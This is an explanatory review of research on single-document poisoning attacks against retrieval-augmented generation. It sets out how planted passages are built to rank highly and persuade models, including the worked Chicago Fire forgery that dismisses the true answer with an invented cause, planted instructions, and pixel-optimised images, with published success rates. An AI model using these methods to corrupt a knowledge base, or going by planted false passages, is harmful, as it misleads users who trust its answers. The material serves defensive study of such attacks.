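# Single-document poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

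## How one planted passage can change an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions using text the system has just looked up, as well as what the model learned in training. This lets an operator add new or private information without retraining the model, but it also gives anyone who can write to the document collection some influence over the answers. In a single-document poisoning attack, someone adds one false document to the collection so that the system gives a chosen wrong answer (the target answer) to a chosen question (the target question).

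The running example is a trivia question also used in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026): "How many episodes are in Chicago Fire season 4?" The correct answer is 23, but the attacker wants the system to answer 24.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages, the units it will later retrieve. For one test in *PoisonedRAG*, the paper that introduced this family of attacks, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) cut a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 100-word blocks and got 21,015,324 passages. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, giving similar vectors to texts about similar things.

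When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that does the matching, gives every passage T a score against the question Q:

score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same network), and Sim measures the similarity of the two vectors they produce. Sim is usually the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. Some systems use cosine similarity, which also divides by the vectors' lengths so that length doesn't affect the score. The retriever passes on the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k.

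The system then combines the question, those passages and the operator's instructions into a single prompt, and the model writes its reply from that prompt. Zou and colleagues instruct the model to give a short answer based on the passages, or to say it does not know if the answer is not there.

The retrieval score measures how closely a passage's vector matches the question's, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it. A fan's summary of Chicago Fire, the network's episode list and a forgery are all ranked this way, and in the basic pipeline the model then receives the top-ranked passages together as plain text.

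### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this research can add text but cannot delete or alter existing text. The genuine passages that give the episode count as 23 therefore stay in the collection, and some will probably reach the model along with the planted one. Zhurekbay and colleagues let the attacker add exactly one document of at most 100 words.

That much write access is not hard to get. Many systems draw on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. If the collection comes from the open web, an attacker can publish a page and wait for a crawler. Company knowledge bases are closed to outsiders, but they take in shared documentation, uploaded files and third-party imports, and an employee can usually edit the internal wiki.

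The attacker also knows the target question, and usually the correct answer. PoisonedRAG does not need the correct answer, but some later attacks mention it in the passage in order to dismiss it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that the attacker can learn the correct answer simply by asking the system before poisoning it.

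The attacker cannot see the retriever's parameters, the model's weights or the operator's instructions. Researchers call this a black-box attack, but the label covers different amounts of contact with the system, and a high success rate means less when the attacker could practice on the target. Zhurekbay and colleagues' attacker never queries the system. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows six exploratory questions, one write and one final check. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker read the model's reasoning and the list of retrieved passages, and revise the document over up to three rounds.

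The attacker wants to cause one wrong answer to one question, not to bring the system down or extract private data. The attack seems to have little effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked a poisoned system 1,000 unrelated questions, it retrieved their black-box passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### Two conditions and one product

For the attack to work, the planted passage must first rank among the top-k retrieved passages, because the model receives no others. The model must then adopt the passage's claim over the other retrieved passages and what it learned in training.

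Retrieval and generation can each fail even when the other succeeds. In one failed attack by Zou and colleagues, the target answer to a question about the carol "What Child Is This?" was John Newton. The retriever fetched a planted passage crediting Newton, but it also fetched a genuine one crediting William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix.

Song and colleagues measure the two steps separately and multiply:

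attack success rate = retrieval success rate × conditional success rate

The retrieval success rate is the share of target questions for which the planted passage enters the top-k results. The conditional success rate is the share of *those* questions for which the model then gives the target answer. Multiplying the two gives the attack's overall success rate. A test reported in April 2026 used the reasoning model Qwen3, 100 questions from the MS-MARCO dataset, and a planted passage refined by repeated trials against the model. The passage reached the top five for 91 questions, and the model gave the target answer for 71 of those 91, or 78%. The overall success rate was therefore 71%.

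Of the 29 failures, 9 happened at retrieval and 20 at the model, so this attacker had more to gain from making the document more convincing than from making it easier to find. The gap was wider when Song and colleagues planted a cruder document, a single sentence giving the target answer, and tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The retriever found the sentence 99% of the time, but the model gave the target answer in only 32.2% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 32%.

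The product is exact only if a success requires the planted passage to have been retrieved. Zhao and colleagues include that requirement in their definition. Many papers count every target answer, even though some appear without any attack. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found the target answer in 17 of 100 replies from a system with a clean collection. This is probably partly because they used HotpotQA, where questions often require a choice between two named people or things. A reply that discusses both will contain the wrong one. Zhurekbay and colleagues address the problem by keeping only questions that the clean system answers correctly.

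### A passage in two parts

A passage can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. A copy of the question is about as similar to it as any text can be, but contains no answer. A persuasive paragraph about a television season may contain the answer and still score below a dozen real pages on the same subject.

PoisonedRAG, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, gets around this by joining two pieces of text end to end, one to attract the retriever and one to carry the false claim. In the black-box version, the first piece is the target question, word for word. For the running example, the passage would open with the question of how many episodes Chicago Fire season 4 has and continue with a few plain sentences about a 24-episode season.

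A language model writes the second part, which is about 30 words long. The attacker then tests it by giving a model that text alone as context and asking the question. If the model does not give the target answer, the attacker has the text rewritten, up to 50 attempts. The average was between one and three attempts, depending on the question set. Attackers who can see the retriever's parameters can use another version, which starts from the question and swaps words to raise the similarity score. This produces an opening that reads like gibberish. On Natural Questions, another standard question set, both versions succeeded 97% of the time.

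Zou and colleagues also tested each part alone on Natural Questions. All of the passages made only from the question reached the top five, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. With only the false claim, 48% of the passages reached the top five and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. With both parts, those figures rose to 96% and 97%. On HotpotQA, though, 99% of the passages containing only the false claim were retrieved. How much the question part matters depends on how many other passages in the collection closely match the question.

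All of these PoisonedRAG figures come from its standard setting, which plants five passages per target question in a system that retrieves five. If the system retrieves all five, the model sees only planted passages. The check on the second part has the same limitation, because it shows that a passage works when nothing contradicts it. The attack is much harder with one planted passage among four genuine ones, and PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell to 48% in that case.

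From 2025 on, researchers cut the poison budget, the number of passages planted per question, to one. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the CorruptRAG attack, argued that planting five was unrealistic because it takes more resources and is easier to notice. They examined the top five passages for 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most questions, fewer than three were relevant. Five planted passages would therefore outnumber the genuine evidence, whereas a single one must be more convincing to the model than that evidence. The poison budget is separate from top-k, the number of passages the system retrieves, though both are often set to five. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), for instance, varies the budget from one to five while keeping top-k at five.

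### False claims and planted instructions

A planted document can also contain instructions. For example, the passage might instruct the model to reply "24" whenever someone asks about Chicago Fire season 4, or to disregard the other passages. This attack, called prompt injection, exploits the tendency of language models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A planted false claim is bad evidence rather than an instruction, so a model can get the answer wrong even when it weighs evidence exactly as its operator intended.

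Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of passage against a language model set up to detect injected instructions. It caught 95% of the planted instructions, and that attack's success rate dropped to 6%. It caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages, and that attack's success rate stayed above 90%. The detector also flagged 20% of the clean material in the CorruptRAG test, so it was more likely to flag clean text than forged text.

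In practice, false claims and planted instructions are harder to separate. Both reach the model by the same route, and papers on false claims routinely test a planted instruction as a comparison attack. Some of CorruptRAG's passages also comment on the reliability of other sources, which puts them somewhere between an instruction and an ordinary factual claim.

### Question sets and scoring

Nearly all of the experiments use the same three public question sets, each with its own collection of passages.

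| Question set | Where the passages come from | Passages | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | Usually answerable from one passage |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | Requires combining facts from several passages |
| MS-MARCO | Web pages found through Bing | 8,841,823 | Everyday web searches |

The usual test takes 100 target questions from each question set and retrieves the top five passages for each question. Zou and colleagues drew their questions at random from those with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and checked by hand that it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues reuse those questions and answers. With only 100 questions, a measured success rate of 71% has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 79%, so a lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

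The scoring rule can change the results much more than that. The older rule is string matching, which counts a success whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the output. It is easy to run and repeatable, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. Zou and colleagues give the example of a reply crediting John Williams with the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and Andrew Lloyd Webber in this one, which string matching scored as a success. It also scored a failure when the target was "2" and the model wrote "two". In the running example, a reply saying that some sources list 24 episodes but the season had 23 would count as a successful attack.

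Under the newer rule, judged endorsement, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the output asserts the target answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judging instructions in *ToxicRAG* (2026) count an output that mentions the false answer to debunk it as a failed attack, and exclude cases where the system gave the false answer before the poisoning.

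Zou and colleagues compared string matching with human readers' judgments, and for their black-box attack the two agreed to within five percentage points on all five models they tested. But they used five planted passages, which left the model little genuine text to contradict the false claim. With a single planted passage, the retrieved text usually contains both answers, so the model is more likely to mention both. Dahal and Xiong scored the same saved outputs with string matching and with the judge, using one planted passage per question and no defence. On HotpotQA, string matching found 60 successes in 100 and the judge found 35. On Natural Questions, the counts were 64 and 42.

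The judge is also imperfect. It returned "uncertain" for nine of those HotpotQA outputs, though even if all nine were endorsements, the total would be 44, well short of 60. In a separate audit, its definite verdicts on endorsement matched those of human readers in 64 of 69 cases. A success rate from string matching is therefore best read as an upper estimate when only one passage is false, and it is not directly comparable to a judged rate because the two measure different things.

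## Matching the question: getting retrieved and ranked

In the usual test, a planted passage must rank in the top five against several million genuine passages to reach the model. This is still the easier of the two conditions to meet.

### Why a copied question scores well

The text whose vector lies closest to a question's is normally the question itself. This is certain with a single encoder and cosine similarity, because a vector's cosine similarity with itself is 1, the maximum. It is likely but not guaranteed with the dot product, or with separate encoders for questions and passages. Zhang and colleagues rely on this in CorruptRAG, which copies the question into the passage, as PoisonedRAG does. The false claim that follows moves the passage's vector away from the question's, but usually not far, because the claim is short and on the same subject.

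Genuine passages seldom match a question this closely, and containing the answer does little to compensate. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured this with pairs of passages that differed in one respect. They compared the two passages' scores over 250 questions, such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?", based on facts that annotators had already marked in Wikipedia articles. The retrievers scored passages higher if they spelled a name exactly as the question did, had the relevant sentence at the start, repeated the name, or left out the surrounding text.

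Length probably matters because the encoder represents a whole passage as one vector. Contriever, the standard retriever in this research, averages the vectors of all the words in the passage, so every sentence about something else weakens the match with the question.

The presence of the answer affected scores less. The original Contriever even gave lower scores, on average, to passages that contained the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to its training, which taught it to match pieces of the same document and did not include questions paired with answers. A version trained further on MS-MARCO did better but shared the other biases.

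The researchers also combined the biases in pairs of passages. One passage in each pair had the name twice at the start, then a sentence about the named thing that did not answer the question. The other had the sentence with the answer, surrounded by eight sentences from an unrelated article. Contriever scored the passage with the answer higher in 0.4% of pairs, and the best of the eight retrievers did so in only 8%. When the researchers added a false answer to the first passage, the retrievers scored it higher every time. On real pages, the answer is not usually surrounded by unrelated text, so these figures exaggerate the advantage an attacker would have in an ordinary collection. But they explain why copying the question into a document before a false claim works. The copied question puts the exact name at the front of a short passage, and the false claim repeats it.

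### Retrieval rates with one planted passage

An attacker can also match the question without copying it, as in AuthChain, the attack presented in *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025). A language model lists the question's entities and the relations between them. For the running example, the entities would be Chicago Fire, season 4 and episodes. The model then writes a passage on the target answer, checks it for all the entities and relations, and revises it until none are missing, which took 1.3 rounds on average. The finished document also cites authorities for the false answer.

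Chang and colleagues compared AuthChain with one-passage versions of PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG. HijackRAG also copies the question, but follows it with text from a public collection of prompt-injection attacks and an instruction to give the target answer. The table shows how often Contriever placed the planted passage in the top five. CorruptRAG has two versions, one with fixed wording and one that a language model has rewritten.

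| Attack | Match with the question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | Copied question | 98% | 100% | 95% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Copied question | 98% | 100% | 99% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PoisonedRAG | Copied question | 99% | 100% | 97% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PoisonedRAG | Copied question | 97% | 100% | 93% | Chang and colleagues |
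| HijackRAG | Copied question | 87% | 100% | 81% | Chang and colleagues |
| AuthChain | Woven-in entities | 94% | 98% | 91% | Chang and colleagues |

CorruptRAG's rates are thus between 98% and 100%, except for the fixed wording on MS-MARCO. When Zhang and colleagues switched the retriever from the dot product to cosine similarity, the fixed wording's rate on MS-MARCO fell from 95% to 88%, while the rewritten version's fell only from 99% to 98%. On Natural Questions, two other retrievers found both versions every time.

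AuthChain scores two or three points lower than PoisonedRAG in the same test because it works the entities into its text. HijackRAG scores lower than both even though it copies the question, probably because its injection text is unrelated to the subject and weakens the match.

Chang and colleagues also tested AuthChain's two halves separately. On Natural Questions, Contriever retrieved the half with the entities and relations 93% of the time and the half with the authorities 65% of the time. On MS-MARCO, the figures were 89% and 68%. Both halves reached 99% on HotpotQA, where Contriever seems to retrieve almost any text on the right subject.

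DenialRAG uses both methods, putting a copy of the question in front of a passage that includes the question's entities. When Zhurekbay and colleagues left the entities out, average attack success across four models fell by about 10 points on each question set. They attribute this mainly to weaker retrieval and topical fit. But poisoned passages are easily retrieved on HotpotQA, so retrieval is unlikely to explain the drop there, and the entities probably also make the passage more convincing to the model.

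### Optimising against a known retriever

An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can swap words in the passage to raise its similarity score, but this adds very little when a copied question already gets the passage into the top five. In Zhang and colleagues' one-passage tests, the swaps raised PoisonedRAG's retrieval rate from 99% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 97% to 98% on MS-MARCO. In *GRADA*, a paper on a defence that reorders retrieved passages, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) found differences of one point or less.

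The optimised text may even weaken the attack at the next step. Averaged over the four GPT models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the optimised PoisonedRAG passages did about 6 points better than the plain ones on Natural Questions and about 6 points worse on both HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

An older method, the corpus poisoning attack, optimises for retrieval alone. The attacker starts with random text and alters it until its vector is as close as possible to the question's. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the retriever found these passages 99% to 100% of the time, but the models gave the target answer for only 1% to 10% of questions. The passages contained no argument for any answer.

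### The cost in unnatural text

A copied question can look odd in a collection of articles. Many of the target questions are raw searches, without capitals or a question mark, and few encyclopedia entries begin that way. Researchers usually measure this oddness with perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

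Chang and colleagues used the small language model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the planted passages, and got averages of 33 for AuthChain, 70 for PoisonedRAG and 381 for HijackRAG. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. At a perplexity of 33, predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as choosing among 33 equally likely tokens.

Copying the question explains only part of this. PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG both copy it, so the gap between PoisonedRAG's 70 and HijackRAG's 381 must come from HijackRAG's injection text. The gap between AuthChain's 33 and PoisonedRAG's 70 is a better guide to the effect of copying, though their passages differ in other ways too. A filter has to catch the forged passages without discarding many genuine ones, so its success depends on how these values compare with those of the genuine passages in the collection.

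The copied question can also make the attack less likely to succeed once the passage has been retrieved. Zheng and colleagues deleted the question from PoisonedRAG passages that had already been retrieved and gave them to the model again. The average success rate rose from 54% to 59%. The question's position also matters. When Zhang and colleagues moved it from the front of the CorruptRAG passages to the end, the retrieval rate on Natural Questions stayed at 98%, but the success rate fell from 97% to 78% for the fixed wording and from 95% to 87% for the rewritten version. In passages this short, the question's position evidently affects the model's answer more than it affects retrieval.

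### When users reword the question

An attacker who copies "How many episodes are in Chicago Fire season 4?" into a poisoned document cannot count on users typing that exact wording. Someone might ask how long the fourth season was. Several papers test this by having a language model paraphrase the target question before the system sees it, which is also a defence that takes little compute. Chang and colleagues ran this test on AuthChain with six models. Each table cell gives the success rate for the original question, then for the paraphrase.

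| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% → 74% | 90% → 89% | 74% → 72% |
| GPT-4 | 75% → 74% | 86% → 91% | 84% → 82% |
| GPT-4o | 81% → 79% | 88% → 91% | 84% → 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% → 73% | 85% → 86% | 79% → 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% → 77% | 86% → 88% | 85% → 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% → 76% | 87% → 87% | 83% → 81% |

Under paraphrasing, the attack loses an average of 2 points on Natural Questions and 3 on MS-MARCO, and gains slightly on HotpotQA. The woven-in entities survive a paraphrase better than exact wording does, but they may not be the reason the attack holds up, because CorruptRAG copies the question and also held up well on two of the three question sets. In Zhang and colleagues' test, paraphrasing lowered CorruptRAG's success by 5 or 6 points on Natural Questions and by 1 to 3 on HotpotQA, and the retriever found the passages as often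 as before.

On MS-MARCO, by contrast, paraphrasing the question lowered the retrieval rate for CorruptRAG's fixed wording from 95% to 82% and its success rate from 92% to 74%. For the rewritten version, retrieval fell from 99% to 88% and success from 96% to 79%. If every success required the planted passage, the success rate among retrieved passages fell from about 97% to about 90% in both cases. On that assumption, roughly two-thirds of the drop in success came from retrieval and the rest from the model's response, since the model also received the paraphrased question.

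Zhurekbay and colleagues ran five attacks through the same paraphrasing step, so their results can be compared more directly. The table gives the average change in success rate across six models, in percentage points.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | −5.3 | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| AuthChain | −4.2 | −0.3 | −6.7 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | −4.2 | +1.0 | −6.2 |
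| DenialRAG | −12.0 | +0.3 | −14.8 |
| Planted instruction | +2.3 | +0.8 | −4.8 |

Paraphrasing reduced the success of AuthChain and CorruptRAG by almost exactly the same amount, so this test gives no sign that including the entities protects an attack better than copying the question. DenialRAG, which does both, lost the most. Depending on the model, its success fell by 8 to 16 points on Natural Questions and by 10 to 19 on MS-MARCO, while on HotpotQA the change was between −3 and +2. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe the effect of paraphrasing as limited, which is fair for the other attacks but understates the effect on their own, DenialRAG. They report only overall success, so it is unclear whether the retriever missed more of the DenialRAG passages or the models were less influenced by them.

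In all three papers, paraphrasing has almost no effect on HotpotQA and the largest effect on MS-MARCO. This is probably because HotpotQA questions contain many names, such as "Random House Tower" and "888 7th Avenue", which a paraphrase has to keep and few other passages contain. MS-MARCO has short everyday searches and the largest collection, so a small loss of similarity can let several genuine passages rank above the planted one.

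Earlier dialogue weakens the attacks more than paraphrasing does. When Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related dialogue before the original target question, AuthChain's average success against GPT-3.5 fell from 79% to 57%, and PoisonedRAG's from 57% to 22%. The researchers suggest that the earlier rounds may contain support for the correct answer. If so, tests on isolated questions make these attacks look stronger than they would be against a chatbot in the middle of a conversation.

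### Whether the passage has to rank first

Systems usually list retrieved passages in order of score, so a planted passage that matches the question very closely tends to come first in the prompt. Some of its influence might come from its position rather than its content, but the evidence on this looks contradictory.

Zheng and colleagues moved PoisonedRAG passages from the top of the retrieved set to the middle. Average attack success fell from 59% to about 50% when the passages didn't include a copy of the question, and from 54% to about 50% when they did. They compare this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt. In a separate test on MS-MARCO, they reordered the five retrieved passages and reported a 17% decrease in attack success.

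Zhurekbay and colleagues found that the planted passage's position made little difference to DenialRAG. They placed the passage at each of five positions among four genuine passages. The success rate stayed between 93% and 95% on Mistral-7B and between 89% and 93% on Llama 3.1 8B.

They also varied the number of passages from 1 to 20, always including the planted one.

| Passages given to the model | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
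|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 83% |

Nineteen genuine passages protected Mistral-7B no better than none. The differences are small for tests on 100 questions. With five passages, Mistral-7B scored 89% in this test but at least 93% at every position in the other, so two similar experiments differed by more than any two positions did.

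Because the researchers inserted the passage themselves, both tests measure only the model's response. In a working system, a larger top-k also makes the retriever more likely to return a lower-scoring passage. Zhang and colleagues let the retriever select the passages and found that CorruptRAG's success stayed about the same as top-k rose from 5 to 30.

On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG's planted passage ranked first for 47% of questions, compared with 90% for PoisonedRAG's. Yet ToxicRAG succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, and PoisonedRAG only 30% to 46%.

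That comparison is shaky because of how first places were counted. The collection held 100 planted passages, one per question, and only 115 to 127 genuine ones. Any planted passage that ranked first counted as a hit, even if it was written for a different question. PoisonedRAG's 90% may therefore include hits from passages unrelated to the question asked.

For ToxicRAG, though, the loose count strengthens the point. If planted passages of any kind ranked first for 47 questions, genuine passages ranked first for the other 53. Llama 3 8B gave the target answer to 88 questions, so at least 41 of those successes occurred with a genuine passage ranked first. However, because the collection was small, the false passage usually had only one relevant genuine passage to overcome.

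ToxicRAG's results with four retrievers also show only a loose link between rank and success. On HotpotQA, one retriever put a planted passage first for 37% of questions, and the attack succeeded 65% of the time. Another put one first for 56% of questions, and the attack succeeded 63% of the time. These figures come from single runs, and results vary a lot between runs. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 88% in the main experiment and 71% in the retriever comparison, though the settings appear to be identical.

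These findings could differ because the attacks' passages contain different things. A PoisonedRAG passage only asserts the false answer. If one passage gives the number of episodes as 23 and another gives it as 24, and the model has no reason to prefer either, their order may determine which answer it gives. DenialRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG passages also explain why other sources give a different answer. That explanation applies equally to passages above and below it, so order should matter less.

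This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied content and position together, and there are simpler explanations. The two position tests used different models, and Zhurekbay and colleagues ran theirs only on Natural Questions. Zheng and colleagues' effect came largely from MS-MARCO. Averaged over passages with and without the copied question, the drop from moving to the middle was 14 points on MS-MARCO, 6 on Natural Questions and less than 2 on HotpotQA. So on Natural Questions, the only question set both groups used, Zheng and colleagues found a drop of about 6 points and Zhurekbay and colleagues found none. A DenialRAG test on MS-MARCO, or a PoisonedRAG test on Mistral-7B, would help to settle the disagreement.

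### One image for many questions

A copied question matches only that question and similar ones. To influence the answers to many different questions with one item, an attacker needs the item's vector to be close to all of theirs, and access to the retriever starts to matter. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues tried this in *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), on systems that store pictures of document pages instead of text. In these systems, one encoder places questions and page images in the same vector space, and a model that can read images writes the answer.

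The attacker starts with an irrelevant page and makes 250 rounds of tiny changes to its pixels, none larger than 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. Each round tries to lower a combined loss:

loss = 2 × retrieval loss + 1 × generation loss

The retrieval loss is the image's similarity to the questions the attacker wants to leave unaffected, minus its similarity to the target questions. The generation loss is low when the model gives the attacker's reply to the target questions and the correct answers to the others. Computing both losses requires access to the internals of the retriever and the answering model.

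Shereen and colleagues added one image to a collection of 1,000 pages. The table shows how often that image ranked first for its target questions. CLIP-L is an older, general-purpose encoder, while ColPali and GME are newer and trained for document retrieval. In the last column, the attacker had no access to the system and asked GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to make the image.

| Target questions | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME | No access |
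|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 20–100% |
| Two unrelated, with different answers | 100% | 50–60% | 40–50% | 48% |
| Five related, with the same answer | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% | 1% |
| All questions | 90–98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack on all questions aimed to make the system refuse to answer, and the researchers tested it on questions they had not used to make the image. It worked against CLIP-L but largely failed against the newer encoders, which placed the image in the top five for at most 19% of questions. Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the encoders arrange their vectors. CLIP-L keeps images and questions in separate regions, so an attacker can move one image closer to the whole group of questions than any other page is. ColPali and GME mix the two, so the questions are scattered among the pages and no single image can be the nearest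 to all of them.

The images made without access partly succeed because they contain text that both the encoder and the answering model can read. This is similar to copying the question into a passage, and it fails in the same way when there are many questions.

Unlike the DenialRAG and CorruptRAG passages, the optimised images were also sensitive to how many pages the system retrieved. With CLIP-L, an image optimised for one question and one retrieved page made the system give the attacker's reply word for word. When the system retrieved five pages, its replies did not resemble the attacker's at all. Optimising the image for five pages restored part of the effect with CLIP-L, but not with ColPali or GME.

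## Telling the model that other sources are wrong

A planted passage that reaches the top five may share the prompt with up to four genuine passages. In the running example, some of these will give the number of episodes as 23, and a PoisonedRAG passage gives the model no reason to prefer 24. Three later attacks supply a reason by discrediting the other sources in advance. CorruptRAG (April 2025) dismisses the correct answer as out of date. DenialRAG (August 2026) calls it a mistake and invents a cause for it. ToxicRAG (September 2026) invents a series of events that overturned the correct answer.

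### How a false passage can account for true ones

The attacker cannot remove the genuine passages but can change what they appear to prove. For a reader who weighs evidence perfectly, finding that several sources give 23 changes the odds of 24 against 23 like this:

new odds = old odds × P(sources give 23 | 24 is right) / P(sources give 23 | 23 is right)

If the season really had 24 episodes, several sources would be unlikely to give 23, so the fraction is small and the odds of 24 fall. But suppose the planted passage adds that many sources counted a two-part finale as one episode. If so, those sources would give 23 whichever number was right. The fraction then rises toward 1, and the genuine passages no longer count against 24, however many there are.

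A poisoned document can deny that the correct answer was ever true, or claim that it was once true but is now outdated. If the model learned in training that a TV season had 23 episodes, a denial directly contradicts that knowledge, whereas an update claim about a more recent event need not. In practice, attackers mix the two.

### CorruptRAG's two sentences

A CorruptRAG passage follows the copied question with two sentences. One uses the words "outdated" and "incorrect" to dismiss the sources that give the correct answer, and the other attributes the target answer to the latest data. Zhang and colleagues chose this wording to exploit language models' tendency to trust recent information.

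The version with fixed wording inserts the two answers, in square brackets, into the same two sentences every time. It never states the false fact in a sentence of its own. For the other version, a language model rewrites the pair as about 30 words of ordinary prose that does state it. The attacker then tests that text on a model, as in PoisonedRAG, and asks for up to five rewrites if it fails. Zhang and colleagues expect the rewritten version to affect related questions too. In their example, the false fact is that we live in the 19th century rather than the 21st, and they expect the fixed wording to fail if a user asks whether we are living in the 19th century. However, they report success rates only for the target questions.

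They compared the attacks with one planted passage per question. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Planted instruction | 85% | 95% | 87% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% | 97% | 96% |

GPT-4o-mini was fairly easy to attack. Against the other three GPT models on Natural Questions, the fixed wording succeeded 89% to 94% of the time, while PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 58% of the time, so the gap between the two attacks was even wider than on GPT-4o-mini.

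The retriever found almost all of both attacks' passages, so retrieval does not explain the gap. Assuming every success required the planted passage, GPT-4o-mini gave the target answer for about 99% of the retrieved fixed-wording passages on Natural Questions and about 70% of the retrieved PoisonedRAG passages.

The update claim does not have to make sense. One question is who hosted and won the first World Cup, for which the correct answer is Uruguay and the target answer is Brazil. No later data could change the winner of a tournament played in 1930, yet GPT-4o-mini answered Brazil for both versions of the passage.

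### Sentence order and deleted words

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the two sentences, so that the target answer came first and the dismissal of other sources came last.

| Version | Order | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | Dismissal, then target answer | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| Fixed wording | Target answer, then dismissal | 88% | 94% | 82% |
| Rewritten | Dismissal, then target answer | 95% | 97% | 96% |
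| Rewritten | Target answer, then dismissal | 92% | 97% | 97% |

The swap made the fixed wording less effective on all three question sets, partly because the passage was retrieved less often. Its retrieval rate fell from 98% to 95% on Natural Questions and from 95% to 89% on MS-MARCO. Among retrieved passages, success fell by about 6 points on Natural Questions, 4 on HotpotQA and 5 on MS-MARCO. The swap hardly affected the rewritten version, perhaps because each of its sentences makes sense without the other.

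In another test, they deleted one keyword at a time, either "outdated" or "incorrect" from the dismissal, or "latest" or "correct" from the sentence with the target answer. The largest drop for the fixed wording was 6 points, when "latest" was deleted on Natural Questions. The rewritten version lost at most 3 points. So the attack does not depend on any single word, and a filter that looks for one of them would be easy to evade.

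These deletions leave most of the argument in place. Without "outdated", the dismissal is a plain denial, and without "incorrect", it is closer to a pure update claim. On the three question sets, the fixed wording succeeded 92%, 96% and 90% of the time as a denial, and 93%, 99% and 93% as an update claim. These differences are too small to show that either form is better, and the other sentence still mentioned the latest data in both cases. The published tests do not include a version without the whole dismissal, so they do not show how much it contributes.

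### DenialRAG's Chicago Fire passage

Zhurekbay and colleagues did run that kind of test, on a passage with more parts. A language model first lists the question's entities and the expected type of answer, then writes an encyclopedia-style passage. The attacker checks that the passage contains the target answer and a rejection of the correct one but, unlike the CorruptRAG and PoisonedRAG attackers, never tests it on a model.

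For the running example, the four parts work as follows.

| Part | Content | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | The season has 24 episodes, with the dates of the first and last broadcasts | Gives the target answer before any dispute about it |
| Evidence weaving | The question's entities, with a mention of 24 separately titled episodes | Keeps the passage close to the question |
| Denial | 23 is a common misconception, from summaries that counted the two-part finale once | Accounts for the genuine passages |
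| Closing authority | Updated network and production records confirm 24 | Ends on the target answer and gives it a source |

Counting a two-part finale once turns 24 into exactly 23, so the invented reason would explain a count of 23 in the other passages. The closing sentence also uses the update claim by referring to updated records.

Zhurekbay and colleagues say earlier attacks avoided the correct answer or referred to it only indirectly, so as not to remind the model of what it already knows. This is true of PoisonedRAG, but both versions of CorruptRAG named the correct answer more than a year before DenialRAG. The new elements in DenialRAG are the outright denial and the specific reason given for it.

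They tested five attacks on eight models and three question sets, and scored the results by string matching. DenialRAG had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 9 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. It did best on Mistral-7B, with success rates of 89% on Natural Questions, 94% on HotpotQA and 86% on MS-MARCO. Its average success rate across all 24 was slightly lower than that of CorruptRAG's rewritten version.

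| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 71% |
| DenialRAG | 68% |
| Planted instruction | 68% |
| AuthChain | 62% |
| PoisonedRAG | 49% |

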